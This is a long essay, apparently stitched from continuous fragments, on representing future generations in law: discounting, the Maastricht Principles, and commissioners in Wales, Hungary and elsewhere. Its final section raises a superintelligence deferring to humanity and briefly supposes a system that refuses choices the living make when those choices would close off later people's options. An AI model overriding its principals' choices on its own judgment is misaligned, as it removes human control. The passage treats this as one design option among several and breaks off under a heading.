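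Indigenous traditions show that people can plan for their descendants without neglecting people alive today, but that doesn't mean governments will do both when they negotiate. In negotiating the Declaration on Future Generations, governments kept the promise to safeguard future interests but weakened the one on climate justice.

The same issue of EJIL (2023) carried a second reply, Peter Lawrence's *International Law Must Respond to the Reality of Future Generations*. In a later book, *Representing Future Generations*, he and Michael Reder find that current climate law and policy have a "massive bias" against future generations' interests. If they are right, the unborn have gained little from the attention that Humphreys thinks they receive at the expense of the living. A government can neglect both the farmer and his great-grandchildren to benefit the same living emitters.

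Humphreys responded to both replies in *Taking future generations seriously* (2023), whose title suggests he did not think he had dismissed future people. He continued the argument with Wewerinke-Singh, Garg and Agarwalla on EJIL's podcast *Do We Have a Responsibility toward Future Generations?* (2024).

Later that year, one of his critics conceded part of his case. In *Echoes Through Time*, Wewerinke-Singh and Ramsay (2024) accept that lawsuits for future generations risk hiding the political causes of climate change by treating everyone as equally responsible and affected. They add that such lawsuits rely on legal systems that colonisers imposed on much of the world. They propose that lawyers tell stories about how ancestors, living people and descendants depend on one another, instead of presenting them as competitors. Such stories may well persuade judges and the public. They are less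 useful to a finance minister who can pay for only one of the vault and the school, because knowing that generations depend on one another does not tell her which to choose.

Humphreys's point about the word "generation" still holds after the exchange. A duty that falls on "the present generation" falls on nobody in particular, and the people with the least to give may end up bearing it. The Maastricht Principles partly avoid this problem. They require the states with the greatest responsibility and capacity to act fastest, and they require states to redress the continuing effects of slavery and colonialism. But Principle 8 returns to the general formula, under which "each generation" must act as trustee of the Earth.

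However, the objection does not justify giving up the idea of future generations altogether. Humphreys worries that concern for the unborn distracts attention from living victims, but the waste site has none. If lawyers could speak only of responsibilities to people now alive, they would struggle to explain what the officials had done wrong.

### Whose descendants count as the future

Emily Jones, a legal scholar at Newcastle University, argues in *No future for future generations* (2025) that the concept of future generations in international environmental law is "deeply exclusionary", because it treats only some humans as future generations. In an earlier article, *Challenging International Environmental Law’s Heteronormativity and Anthropocentrism*, she used the concept as an example of the field's heteronormative values, which take heterosexual life as the norm. Talk of a legacy invites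 people to think of their own children and grandchildren, which makes parents look like the natural guardians of the future.

The legal definitions exclude no one, since Principle 1 covers every person who will exist. Politicians and judges exclude people when they imagine who future generations will be. Most people born in the rest of this century will be born in countries that are now poor or middle-income, so a European minister who pictures her own grandchildren is not picturing typical members of those generations. Jones's criticism therefore strengthens Humphreys's, because a government that pictures the future as its own citizens' descendants can neglect poor foreigners both now and in the next century.

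Jones also objects that the concept excludes everything that isn't human. Her essay *Why doesn't the law care about more-than-human future generations?*, written for MOTH, a project on more-than-human rights, describes the Māori concept of *whakapapa*, roughly genealogy, which connects people with land and other living things. She quotes the Māori scholar Christine Jill Winter, who asks what would happen if people understood generations "not in competitive sequences, but synchronically", so that past, present and future beings form one community. Colombia's Supreme Court came close to this idea in the Amazon case, when it extended the protection of fundamental rights to other people, animals and plants, and those not yet born.

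This doesn't remove the competition, although it is an attractive way to think about a forest or a fishery, where people and other species lose together. Jones describes responsibilities to all future beings, including bacteria, whales and rocks, and officials who accepted them all would have more claims to weigh against the school.

### How discounting works

Governments often settle such conflicts with a number. Discounting means giving a future harm or benefit less weight the later it occurs, usually at a fixed rate per year. At 3%, officials divide the harm by 1.03 for every year of delay:

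weight today = harm ÷ (1 + rate)^years

When officials discount future deaths at 3 percent a year, one million deaths one year from now count as about 971,000 deaths today. One million deaths in 100 years count as about 52,000, because officials divide by 1.03 for each year, or by about 19.2 in total. The rate greatly affects the result, especially over the 300 years before the waste leaks.

| Yearly rate | One million deaths in 100 years count as | One million deaths in 300 years count as |
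|---|---|---|
| 1% | 370,000 | 51,000 |
| 3% | 52,000 | 141 |
| 5% | 7,600 | less than 1 |

Discounting is harmless when applied to money. If a clean-up will cost €1 million in 100 years and savings earn 3% a year above inflation, the state needs to set aside only about €52,000 now, though this works only if it actually does so. The same reasoning does not extend to lives, because they cannot be invested to earn interest.

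Principle 6(e) lists valuing future lives and rights less than present ones as a form of "intergenerational discrimination". This includes "discounting the impacts and burdens of present conduct" on future lives and rights. Read literally, that covers every kind of discounting, but officials discount for at least three reasons, and only one of them looks like discrimination.

### Wealth, uncertainty and time

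Economists often build the rate from two parts:

rate = time preference + (growth × the weight given to wealth)

If officials discount benefits by 1% a year just for coming later, expect incomes to grow by 2% a year and set the weight on wealth at 1, the discount rate is 3%. Two-thirds of that rate comes from the expected growth in incomes, not from valuing later people less. After a century of 2% growth, people will be about seven times richer, so a loss of €700 will hurt them about as much as a loss of €100 hurts someone today.

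Discounting for wealth is fair because it applies to the living too. By the same rule, €100 matters more to the Bangladeshi farmer than to the German shareholder. It can also help later people. If climate change leaves them poorer than the living, their losses should count for more. There is little reason for the Maastricht Principles to forbid it, and it would improve some judgments in the Commentary. Basson and colleagues treat it as discrimination when governments deal with present crises by unsustainably running up large national debts that later generations must repay. Whether a debt is unfair surely depends partly on how rich the people who repay it will be, and on whether they inherit anything useful, such as a railway.

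This reasoning applies to money but not to deaths. If contaminated water kills a woman who is seven times richer than her ancestors, she loses no less than they would have. Officials who apply the full 3% to deaths are misapplying an argument about income.

Uncertainty is also a legitimate reason to give a harm less weight. Basson and colleagues weigh each possible harm by its probability, so they can hardly think Principle 6(e) forbids doing so.

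However, a fixed yearly discount rate is a poor way to allow for uncertainty. To justify 3% by uncertainty alone, officials would have to believe there was a 95% chance that deaths predicted for 100 years from now would not happen. But engineers may be almost certain that the waste site's containers will fail. The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, used a rate of 0.1% a year to allow for the risk that humanity would die out. At that rate, a million deaths in 100 years still count as about 905,000.

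Once officials have allowed for wealth and uncertainty, the only reason left to discount a future harm is that it comes later. Someone who discounts for time alone holds that a death matters less because of its date, even if it is equally certain and the person is equally rich. The drafters can reasonably forbid this, and few experts would object. Crespi (2011) quotes a summary of a 2007 symposium on discounting, according to which most analysts think that future generations should count, and "most likely count equally" to the living.

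Closeness to a person is different from closeness in time, so the permission to care more about those close to us, as parents do, is a weak defence of discounting for time. A shareholder has no closer tie to a stranger in Bangladesh today than to one in 2126, and a yearly discount rate would reduce the weight of his own great-grandchildren along with everyone else's.

The legal support for this part of Principle 6(e) is thin. Basson and colleagues cite the Philippine, Colombian and German rulings, but in the passages they quote, the judges discuss the destruction of forests, a dignified life and the fair division of a carbon budget, not discount rates. The German ruling is the most relevant because the judges refused to let one generation leave drastic emissions cuts to the next, but a state can divide burdens unfairly without discounting anything.

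A more serious difficulty is that counting everyone equally could require too much of the living. Suppose a project costs people today €1 billion and gives later people benefits worth €10 million a year for ever. At a discount rate of 3%, those benefits are worth about €333 million, so the government rejects the project. Without a discount, the project pays for itself after 100 years, and its total benefits keep growing without limit. Many other projects would also pass this test, and the living could end up giving away most of what they have. Allowing for growing wealth reduces the problem but may not remove it. It would be more honest to limit directly how much anyone must sacrifice than to pretend that later people matter less, and Principle 7(c) contains such a limit.

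### The limit in Principle 7(c)

Principle 7(c) of the *Maastricht Principles on The Human Rights of Future Generations* requires states to impose "reasonable restrictions" on activities that undermine the rights of future generations. These restrictions must correct the vastly unequal control of resources among living people, and must not place disproportionate burdens on disadvantaged groups. The restrictions also "must not impair or nullify" the human rights of present generations.

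"Impair" is more plausibly read as covering only some interferences with a right. If it covered all of them, states could restrict very little, since closing a coal mine affects the miners' right to work and protecting a forest may reduce what a nearby family can grow to eat. Principle 3 also lets states limit the rights of both present and future generations where international law expressly permits it, so "impair" cannot cover every limit. Principle 21(e) singles out "essential levels" of social, economic and cultural rights, which states must secure for the living while enabling later generations to secure them too. A restriction could then count as impairing a right if it had no lawful justification or pushed someone below those levels. On this reading, closing a mine would not impair the miners' rights if they received retraining and an income, but closing the only clinic available to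 patients would impair theirs.

Citing Brown Weiss, Basson and colleagues acknowledge that there will sometimes be "trade-offs", because money spent on today's poor is not available for long-term problems. They refer to her principles of options, quality and access for guidance. These principles describe what each generation should pass on, but they do not rank present needs against future ones, such as a clinic against an aquifer. They also quote the UN Secretary-General's 2013 report, which states that the poorest "should not be called upon to make sacrifices" for humanity's long-term good, but also that the needs of the living do not always come first.

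To reduce the conflict, the Principles make justice among the living part of justice between generations. Principle 7(a) requires states to remedy violations now, partly to avoid passing them on to later generations. This often works. For example, a girl who goes to school is likely to have healthier and better educated children. It works less well when the remedy for today's poverty harms people born later.

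### A poor country's gas

Suppose a country of 20 million people, most of them poor, finds gas off its coast. Extracting it would earn the government $1 billion a year for 25 years, and the government would spend the money on clinics. Burning the gas would release about 20 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 500 million tonnes in all. Suppose also that the clinics would prevent 20,000 deaths over the next ten years, and that the emissions would cause 40,000 deaths about a century from now.

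An economist who discounts the later deaths at 3% a year counts them as about 2,100 and recommends drilling. Principle 6(e) rules out that calculation, at least if the discount is for time alone. If every death counts equally, drilling will kill twice as many people as it saves. Principle 16 also forbids drilling because it will contribute to a foreseeable and substantial risk. But if the government bans drilling and has no other way to pay for the clinics, 20,000 living people will die. That would clearly impair their rights, so Principle 7(c) forbids the ban.

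The two Principles also value people differently. Under Principle 6(e), a future life is worth as much as a present one, but Principle 7(c) bars the state from sacrificing the basic rights of the living even to prevent a larger number of violations later. The drafters could defend this by saying that rights are not quantities to be added up. But the unborn are supposed to have rights too, and Principle 7(c) gives them no matching protection against the living.

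The principles place more of the burden on richer countries. Principle 19(b) gives a poor country more time to phase out fossil fuels than a rich one. Principle 20(c) requires states to ensure that developing countries do not bear disproportionate costs, and Principle 24 obliges states to provide assistance according to their means. If richer countries paid the $1 billion a year, the clinics could open and the gas could stay in the ground. That would be $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, provided that no other producer sold more gas to make up the difference. The government would also have to look for money domestically. Brown Weiss warned that short-term benefits "often go only to the few", and if a small elite owns most of the country's wealth, the government could tax that elite before claiming that only gas can pay for clinics.

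The Principles resolve the conflict only if rich states provide the money. In 2007, Ecuador offered to leave the oil under part of its Yasuní national park untouched if other countries paid it $3.6 billion, about half the oil's value. By 2013 it had received about $13 million, and the government abandoned the plan. The Principles treat the rich states in such a case as violators, but they give no guidance on what the poor government should do next.

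Humphreys's objection is useful here because the scale of the problem shows who is mainly responsible for it. If 50 poor countries each developed a gas field of this size, their combined emissions over 25 years would be 25 billion tonnes, less than the world now emits from fossil fuels in one year. Telling those countries to give up their clinics for the sake of the unborn, while richer countries keep burning fossil fuels, would confuse responsibilities in the way he describes.

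The poor country's government still needs a rule in the meantime. *Due Regard for Future Generations* argues that the duty not to harm other states requires governments to address future generations' interests in proportion to what is at stake, and at least to avoid "manifestly excessive adverse impacts". Under that test, the choice between 20,000 present deaths and 40,000 later ones would be close, but it would no longer be close if the later deaths numbered 2 million.

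The test still favours the living, since a government that simply counted lives would not drill. A government defending the test might answer that later governments can build sea walls or remove carbon from the air, whereas nobody can save a patient who has already died. That is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but officials should already have included it in their estimate of 40,000, so they can't use it again to make those deaths matter less.

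A sensible rule would let the government extract enough gas to pay for the clinics as long as it had no other way to fund them. If richer states offered the money, it would have to stop drilling.

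## How people not yet born can be represented

When a government decides whether to develop a gas field, people and companies can protest or lobby. People who will be born a century later can do neither, so they go unheard unless someone alive today speaks for them. A proxy representative is a person or body that speaks for people who can neither appoint nor dismiss it. A few parliaments have created such a representative, and the Maastricht Principles would oblige every state to do so. The unborn can also be represented in a lawsuit, but lawsuits usually start after officials have decided, whereas a commissioner or a member of parliament can influence the decision itself.

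### What could replace an election

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the American political theorist Hanna Pitkin described two formal ways to recognise a representative: the people she speaks for have authorised her to act, or they can hold her to account afterwards. A member of parliament usually passes both tests, because voters elect her and can vote her out. A guardian for the people who will live above a waste site in 300 years would pass neither. Pitkin thought that representing people also means acting in their interests and responding to their wishes. The guardian can try to act in the future residents' interests but cannot respond to their wishes, because they do not have any yet.

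A legal mandate is the most obvious substitute for an election. Parliament can create the guardian by law, define its duties and protect its budget. Officials then have to take the guardian seriously, but its authority comes from living voters, whose representatives can withdraw it. A mandate may also be too vague to enforce. According to the Caerphilly Observer, Mick Antoniw, a Labour member of the Welsh Parliament, recalled that the law behind Wales's commissioner began as a bill on sustainability, until nobody could define the word. He said that "future generations" might seem "equally nebulous".

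A hydrologist can estimate when the waste containers will fail and where the water will flow, but her expertise cannot settle whether the government should seal the site for good, in case later people forget the danger, or keep it open, in case they invent a better method. Two honest experts could agree on every measurement and still give opposite advice on behalf of the same future generations.

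A representative might instead share the interests of the people she speaks for, as a farmer does who wants to leave fertile land to her grandchildren. This works as long as their interests coincide. But the unborn most need separate representation when protecting them requires sacrifices from the living, and the farmer's interests are most likely to diverge from theirs in those cases.

Public scrutiny is another possibility. The philosopher Anja Karnein, whom Basson and colleagues quote in their commentary on the Maastricht Principles, argues that the living should justify their decisions to future generations as if those people were present. The living will make mistakes, but if the mistakes are sincere, later people will have no reason to feel disrespected. Basson and colleagues add that governments should archive their reasons so that later people can examine them. This is a good practice,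 although only living people can reward or punish a representative during her career.

A well-designed office can combine these substitutes, with a clear mandate, good scientists and a duty to publish its reasons. It will still lack the authority that an election gives, and this lack matters more as the office's power grows.

### What Principle 22 requires

Principle 22 requires that future generations have meaningful and effective representation in any decision that may affect their human rights. States must create bodies for this purpose "at all levels" and guarantee their independence. The Principle's examples are ombudspersons, guardians, trustees, commissioners, designated seats in parliament, national tribunals to protect nature, and national human rights institutions. It also requires states to protect campaigners for future generations from threats and prosecution.

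Basson and colleagues base this on the principle that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, which they find in the human right to take part in public affairs. But the main treaty on civil and political rights gives that right to "every citizen", and nobody is a citizen before birth. Principle 22 therefore develops the law more than it clarifies it.

Representing future generations does not seem to require recognising them as independent rights-holders, although some writers say it does. A commissioner, like the young claimants in Ontario, can speak for future generations before anyone has settled whether they hold rights, and the Welsh commissioner does roughly this.

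The Principle doesn't specify how much power these bodies should have. The political scientist Michael Rose lists several ways they can exert influence, including advice, legislative proposals, monitoring and audits. Basson and colleagues want some of them to also have stronger powers, such as a suspensive veto, which delays a law without defeating it, or the ability to start legal proceedings.

The evidence that states already represent future generations is weaker than it looks. One list includes offices in six countries that "serve to represent future generations", but Norway's is an ombudsman for children, those in New Zealand and Canada are environmental watchdogs, and Libya's appears only in a draft constitution. Another cited example is the commission for the rights of future generations in Tunisia's 2014 constitution, but Tunisia replaced that constitution in 2022. Hungary, Finland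 and Wales are better examples, and Israel had the boldest early one.

### Two strong offices that did not last

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001 and put a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, in charge. Shoham could demand information from public bodies and comment on bills in most fields other than defence and foreign affairs. He could also ask for time to prepare an opinion, which could hold up a bill. A minister who needs a law by the end of the year may prefer amending it to waiting, so even a short delay gives a commissioner bargaining power.

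When Shoham's term ended in 2006, the Knesset did not replace him, and it later abolished the post. Two academics, Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor MacKillop, blamed the commissioner's considerable powers, including the power to delay legislation, in evidence to the Welsh Parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee for its report *Fit for the Future?* (2026). This is plausible, since the commissioner could delay the bills of the members who decided whether to keep the post. But Shinui, the party that had championed the commission, also lost all its seats in the 2006 election, so a weaker office might have lapsed too.

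Hungary's parliament created a commissioner for future generations in 2007 and elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, the following year. Fülöp had a staff of lawyers and scientists and investigated complaints from the public. He could also take part in court cases and act to halt environmentally damaging projects, which made his role closer to a regulator's than an adviser's.

In 2012, under a new constitution, Hungary merged its separate ombudsmen into a single commissioner for fundamental rights. The ombudsman for future generations became one of the commissioner's deputies, with a much smaller staff and few powers to act alone. Yet the same constitution strengthened the written duty that this office monitored, by obliging the state to preserve natural resources for future generations.

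Even so, the duty has had some effect. In 2018 Hungary's Constitutional Court relied on it to strike down a bill that would have let people drill shallow wells without a permit, because uncontrolled drilling could damage groundwater that later generations will need. The case reached the Court because the president referred the bill to it, so the outcome depended on a politician's willingness to act.

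Both countries gave the proxy real power, and the politicians it could obstruct then reduced or removed that power. A constitution can protect an office from a hostile majority only if the majority is too small to replace the constitution, and Hungary's majority was large enough to replace it.

### Finland's committee of politicians

Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament from different parties. Once in each electoral term, the government sends parliament a report on long-term questions, and the committee drafts parliament's response. It also studies the effects of new technology.

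Voters elect the committee's members, so it does not face the usual objection that nobody chose the representative. But the members answer to people who can vote now, and nothing obliges them to side with later generations when interests conflict, so they are not really proxies for the unborn. The committee also rarely deals with bills, so other legislators can ignore its conclusions when they vote.

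If Finland planned to bury waste unsafely, the committee could describe the danger early and in detail but could not delay the plan. Its lack of power may be why it has survived, though three or four countries are too few to show that weak bodies generally last longer than strong ones. Its most useful effect may be on its own members, some of whom later become ministers.

### Wales's commissioner

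Wales's 2015 Well-being of Future Generations Act now applies to 55 public bodies, according to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). These bodies must set objectives that serve seven national goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales, and balance short-term needs against long-term ones. A commissioner's task is to act as guardian of "the ability of future generations to meet their needs".

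The commissioner mostly gives advice. His strongest power, under section 20 of the Act, is to investigate how a public body works and make recommendations. The body must take part and respond, but it does not have to follow the recommendations. The current commissioner, Derek Walker, told the Senedd committee that he has the weakest type of commissioner role in Wales. His deputy compared the role to a coach's. The Welsh Language Commissioner can set and enforce legal standards, and the Children's Commissioner can usually point to a declaration of rights.

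In one widely reported case, Walker's predecessor, Sophie Howe, opposed a £1.6 billion extension of the M4 motorway, which the First Minister later cancelled. Basson and colleagues quote the writer Roman Krznaric's view that observers considered her opposition instrumental in stopping it. Her influence is hard to measure, because the First Minister gave the cost and the environmental damage as his reasons. Howe was among the witnesses who told the Senedd committee that it is hard to prove that the Act caused any particular decision.

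The committee spent much of 2025 evaluating the Act and heard from nearly 350 members of the public. In March 2026 it reported that progress was "mixed", with good practice in some places but no system-wide change. The Auditor General for Wales had found that the Act was influencing planning and everyday decisions, but that some public bodies had given it "little or no explicit consideration". The Institute of Welsh Affairs, a think tank, warned of "future-generations washing", in which an organisation adopts the Act's vocabulary and carries on as before.

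Lack of money is one reason for the slow progress. The economist Calvin Jones told the committee that the commissioner had £1.6 million a year to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion. Section 20 reviews are expensive, and new accounting rules prevent Walker from saving up for them. The committee counted two reviews, both by Howe. The commissioner's office has since published a page for another, *Section 20 Review – Project Ynni* (2026).

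Enforcement of Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act is weak. Several organisations pointed out that nobody has successfully used the Act to challenge a public body's decision. Caer Smyth, a law lecturer at Cardiff University, thought that courts could enforce some of its duties, but these concern only how officials make decisions. The Act therefore mostly protects future generations' interests without giving anyone enforceable rights, which the Welsh Government said was a deliberate choice.

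Opinion was fairly evenly divided on whether to toughen the Act. Some health and environmental officials feared that public bodies would stop cooperating with the commissioner and do only what the law required. The committee recommended a moderate change, letting the commissioner go to court when a public body's decision conflicts with the Act. It also wants the Senedd, instead of the government, to appoint and fund the commissioner. The funding reform may matter more, because ministers control the budget of an office whose job includes criticising them.

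### Indigenous practices of deciding for descendants

Walker traces the inspiration for the Welsh Act to the seven-generations principle of the Iroquois, or Haudenosaunee. Under a version of their Great Law published in English in 1916, chiefs are to keep in view "the unborn of the future Nation" as well as the living. If a generation lasts about 25 years, seven generations cover about 175 years. That would include the people who might die from the gas field's emissions in a century, but not those living near the waste site in 300 years.

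The institutions behind the "seven generations" principle help make leaders accountable to people not yet born. By tradition, senior women known as clan mothers choose the chiefs and can remove them, so living members of the nation can dismiss a chief who neglects the unborn. This works best in a community whose members expect their descendants to live on the same land under the same law. A ministry that merely puts "seven generations" in its strategy adopts the time horizon but gives no one the power to enforce it.

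In New Zealand, a 2017 law recognises the Whanganui River as a legal person and gives it two human representatives. The river's Māori peoples and the government each nominate one, so neither alone chooses the river's representatives. They represent the river, not people born later, but a healthy river will serve those people too.

Principle 22 requires states to recognise bodies that Indigenous Peoples, peasants and traditional communities have set up to represent future generations. This is better than states copying these communities' ideas, because each community keeps control of who speaks. Still, such a body speaks first for its own community's descendants. If it approved a mine that would poison a river in another country, people born there later would need a different advocate.

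### Speaking as a person from the future

In Japan, researchers have asked ordinary people to imagine that they are the future generation. The economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and his colleagues started this movement, called Future Design. According to Basson and colleagues, it draws on the seven-generations principle.

The best-known laboratory experiment is *Negotiating with the future* (2017), by Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and two colleagues. Students played a game in groups of three, with each group representing a generation. Each group chose between an option that paid it more but reduced what the next group could earn, and one that paid it less but left the next group's choices unchanged.

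Suppose the greedy option pays 3,600 yen and the sustainable one 2,700, and each greedy choice lowers both amounts by 900 yen for every later group. If four groups all choose the greedy option, they earn 3,600, 2,700, 1,800 and 900 yen, or 9,000 in total. If all four choose the sustainable option, they earn 10,800. Each group earns 900 yen more by choosing the greedy option, whatever earlier groups did, but the four together earn 1,800 yen less when they all choose it.

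In some groups, the researchers asked one of the three members to represent later generations. About 60% of these groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of the groups without such a member. This is a large effect for a simple intervention. However, each group of three makes one decision, so even a hundred students provide only about 33 observations. The students may also have guessed what the researchers hoped to see, and giving up a few hundred yen is a small sacrifice compared with closing a mine.

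Saijo, Shibly Shahrier and Koji Kotani later tried a variant in Bangladesh, with sequences of six generations, each a group of three people. Everyone in a group first imagined being the next generation and wrote a request to the present one, then returned to their own position and decided. These groups chose the sustainable option significantly more often than groups that only discussed the choice. The result suggests that the effect is not limited to Japanese students, but it is not an independent replication because Saijo worked on both studies.

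The method has also been tried outside the laboratory. In the town of Yahaba, in northern Japan, some residents discussed local policy as themselves, while others discussed it as if they were living there in 2060. The present-day groups concentrated on current problems, while the 2060 groups made more ambitious plans that built on the town's long-term strengths. When the two sides negotiated a joint list of policies, more than half of the list came from the 2060 groups.

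The residents who agreed on this list were not a legislature, and the town had not put the same policies to a comparable group that skipped the exercise. It is also unclear how long the change of outlook lasts once people return to their everyday concerns. Even so, these experiments suggest that concern for later people depends partly on how a meeting is run, and meetings are much easier to change than human nature. Officials planning the waste site could ask half of their committee to spend a day playing the role of residents of the valley in the 2300s. The exercise would give no one a mandate from those residents, but it might reveal a danger that everyone had overlooked.

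### Seats, votes and assemblies

A proxy with a seat in parliament could vote as well as speak. The Norwegian political theorist Kristian Ekeli proposed reserving some seats for representatives of future generations, with the same powers as other members. Living people would still elect them, and if everyone could vote for these seats, parties would probably put up their usual candidates and campaign on their usual issues. In the 1990s, the British political theorist Andrew Dobson suggested that only supporters of environmental sustainability should elect such representatives. These voters would probably choose more dedicated representatives, but the arrangement would also give one political movement extra seats.

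Under Ekeli's other proposal, no one has to decide who speaks for the unborn. A third of the members of parliament could delay a bill until after the next election, or force a referendum on it, if they believed it could seriously harm future generations. Any party could use this power, and the living would still make the final decision. However, the power can stop only new laws. It would have held up a law approving the waste site, but it could not force a government to pass a climate law. An opposition party could also misuse it to block any bill it disliked.

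Some countries reserve seats for young people or require parties to nominate them. Basson and colleagues mention Uganda, Kenya, Rwanda and Morocco, among others, but they oppose treating children as proxies for the unborn. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure supports youth quotas as a matter of fairness between people alive at the same time, but considers them "sub-optimal" for protecting people whose lives will not overlap with anyone now alive.

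Bidadanure's distinction is sound. A 20-year-old member of parliament has a personal reason to care about the climate in 2080, but not about a leak in the 2300s. She may not even look as far ahead as 2080, since young people also have immediate concerns such as rent. The same problem affects a proposal the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill floated in 2019 to give younger people's votes more weight. In his illustration, the vote of someone aged 18 to 27 would count six times as much as that of someone aged 68 or over. This would shift power toward people with more years ahead of them, but no voter would have a personal stake in the 23rd century.

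MacAskill and the philosopher Tyler John later proposed broader reforms in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021). They argued that governments neglect the distant future because they know too little about it, care too little about it, and work within institutions that reward quick results. Their proposals address these causes separately. Research bodies inside government would study long-term trends and keep records of what worked. Officials would publish "posterity impact statements" on how a proposed law would affect later generations. Citizens chosen by lot would meet in futures assemblies, hear from experts and advise the government. The most ambitious proposal would devote one house of parliament to future generations, with its members also chosen by lot.

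If members are chosen by lot rather than elected or appointed, they do not have to please voters or donors to keep their seats, and no minister can pick people who already agree with the government. But this removes only some of the pressure to favour the present, because members still have present concerns such as mortgages and elderly parents. They may also know nothing about technical subjects such as groundwater. Critics may also ask why 100 unelected people should be able to block a law that elected legislators have passed.

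A related idea is for parliament to set aside part of each member's pension and ask an assembly 30 years later to decide how much of it the member had earned. Members would then have a financial reason to care how people would judge their decisions 30 years on. If members of the later assembly expected to be judged in the same way, the incentive might extend further, because each assembly would try to guess what the next would value. The scheme could easily fail, because a later parliament could cancel it and keep the money.

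Impact statements would be the easiest of these reforms to adopt, but the Welsh experience suggests that they could become the box-ticking exercise that Lawrence feared from "due regard". A futures assembly would make this less likely if it examined the statements in public and ministers had to reply to it.

### Whether a proxy brings its own politics

Anyone who claims to speak for people not yet born may be speaking for themselves. People living in 2100 cannot contradict a commissioner today the way voters can correct a politician who misrepresents them. Walker's 2026 annual report opens with a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in Wales in 2050, who thanks present-day people for their difficult decisions. She also repeats "Cymru Can", the title of Walker's strategy. The device makes the future vivid, but it also has an imagined member of the generation he represents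 endorse his programme before any real ten-year-old of 2050 has been born.

Walker has also taken sides on current political questions, as in Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* and *Workers need Real Living Wage to prepare for a changing world* (2026). On these questions, it is hard to separate what later people need from what a particular commissioner thinks is good for Wales. Both policies may be wise, but people in 2100 might be glad of the research and industry that data centres made possible, and living workers can vote for higher wages themselves.

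Defenders can reply that every representative has political views and that leaving future people without a proxy is also a political choice. If nobody speaks for the valley's future inhabitants, ministers will decide what happens to them with only living voters to please. The law also lets guardians of young children use their own judgement. The comparison is limited, however, because a court can remove a child's guardian and the child may be able to sue when she grows up, while people born in 300 years will never be able to hold today's guardian responsible. The reply is a reason not to disqualify a proxy for its opinions, but it does not justify letting the proxy impose them.

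A proxy could represent only the needs that people will have on almost any view of a good life, such as clean water. This would keep the proxy out of many ordinary political disputes, but it would also make the proxy less useful in cases such as the poor country's gas field, where the basic needs of the living and the unborn conflict. In such cases, the proxy should argue for the people who would die later, but an elected government should decide.

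A proxy's powers can also depend on how wrong its judgement could be. A right to see documents and receive a public answer does little harm even if the commissioner is badly mistaken. A power to delay needs better safeguards, such as a time limit and a duty to give reasons. A permanent veto would be very hard to justify, because it would let an unelected person overrule the living based on wishes that nobody can check. Where experts disagree, such as on whether to seal the waste site, parliament could appoint two advocates to argue for different options on behalf of the same future residents, so that neither could claim to be their only true representative.

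### New institutions in 2025 and 2026

The European Union has assigned intergenerational fairness to a member of its executive, the European Commission, but has not created an independent proxy for future generations. Glenn Micallef is the first commissioner with this responsibility, and his portfolio also includes youth, culture and sport. JESC's *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy* reports that campaigners had wanted a commissioner for future generations. Its full title describes the result as "a cautious first step".

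The European Commission's March 2026 *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* has no direct legal force. Its planned measures include training officials to think about the future, an index of fairness between generations, and a progress report in early 2028. The Commission also describes existing national bodies as examples to follow, including Malta's Guardian of Future Generations, which checks that government policies do not harm the people who will live there later.

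The Foundation for the Rights of Future Generations, a German think tank, reports in *The EU Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) that a citizens' panel consulted by the Commission called for an independent council with two chambers, which the EU strategy leaves out. The foundation also warns that the Commission's existing tools for long-term planning have had limited influence. It observes that the most important means of sharing wealth between generations, such as taxes and pensions, remain mainly with national governments.

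An index could still be useful if it measured what people born later will inherit. The Commission says the index will capture inequalities "across current generations and over time". But if most of the indicators concern housing costs and youth unemployment, a government could improve its score without doing anything for people born after 2100. The Good Lobby's *Europe's first intergenerational fairness strategy falls short on action* (2026) similarly criticises the whole strategy for having too few concrete measures.

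With the proposed UN envoy still on hold, the most interesting new plan for a proxy may be in New Zealand. The Opportunity Party campaigned in the 2026 election for a Future Generations Act modelled partly on Wales's. News Wire's *Former MPs urge NZ to pass a Future Generations Act* (2026), an AI-written summary of reports by RNZ and 1News, describes a commissioner with a five-year term whom no minister could direct. The process that funds the Ombudsman and the Auditor-General would also fund the commissioner, avoiding the main weakness of the Welsh arrangement. Governments would have to disclose the long-term costs and risks of major policies, including the cost of doing nothing. The commissioner would also run citizens' assemblies to help set national goals.

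The party estimates the cost at about NZ$5 million a year. Sixteen former politicians and heads of public agencies, including former prime minister Geoffrey Palmer, have signed a petition for the law. A poll commissioned by campaigners found that 82% of New Zealanders would support a law requiring governments to consider the long term, but people may agree with that aim more readily than with the taxes or restrictions it might lead to.

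During the campaign, the leaders of the two largest parties were unimpressed by the proposal. Christopher Luxon of the National Party thought it sounded like "more waffle", and Labour's Chris Hipkins doubted that such laws could ever be more than talk. Hipkins's doubt is reasonable because the commissioner would have independence and information but apparently no power to delay anything. But the election result gave the proposal a chance. The final count left the governing coalition one seat short of a majority, and Opportunity was still setting out its terms on 28 November, according to News Wire's *Opportunity says the status quo on climate would meet its coalition bottom line* (2026).

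## Whether a superintelligence that defers to humanity must count the unborn

A commissioner for future generations can advise a parliament or delay it, but living voters keep the final say. Who should have the final say would matter far more if someone built a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. One proposal for making such a system safe is deference, meaning that humanity's collective choice determines what the system does. The proposal doesn't specify who belongs to humanity. About 8.2 billion people are alive, and more than 10 billion more will probably be born before 2100. If the system carries out a choice made only by the living, it may also determine how everyone born later lives.

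One answer is that only the living choose, and the unborn benefit to the extent that the living care about them. This treats later people as having interests, which the living can weigh as they like. A second answer is that the living choose, but the system refuses any choice that would close off later people's options. Such limits resemble an objective duty, because they bind the living without giving anyone born later a claim. The third and most generous answer is that the system predicts the preferences of the unborn and counts them with everyone else's. This is closest to a right, because the system would owe each later person a share in the decision.

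The legal texts on future generations do not discuss deference, and the main writings on deference contain little about the unborn. Matching the three answers to interests, duties and rights therefore goes beyond both.

### Leaving the choice to the living

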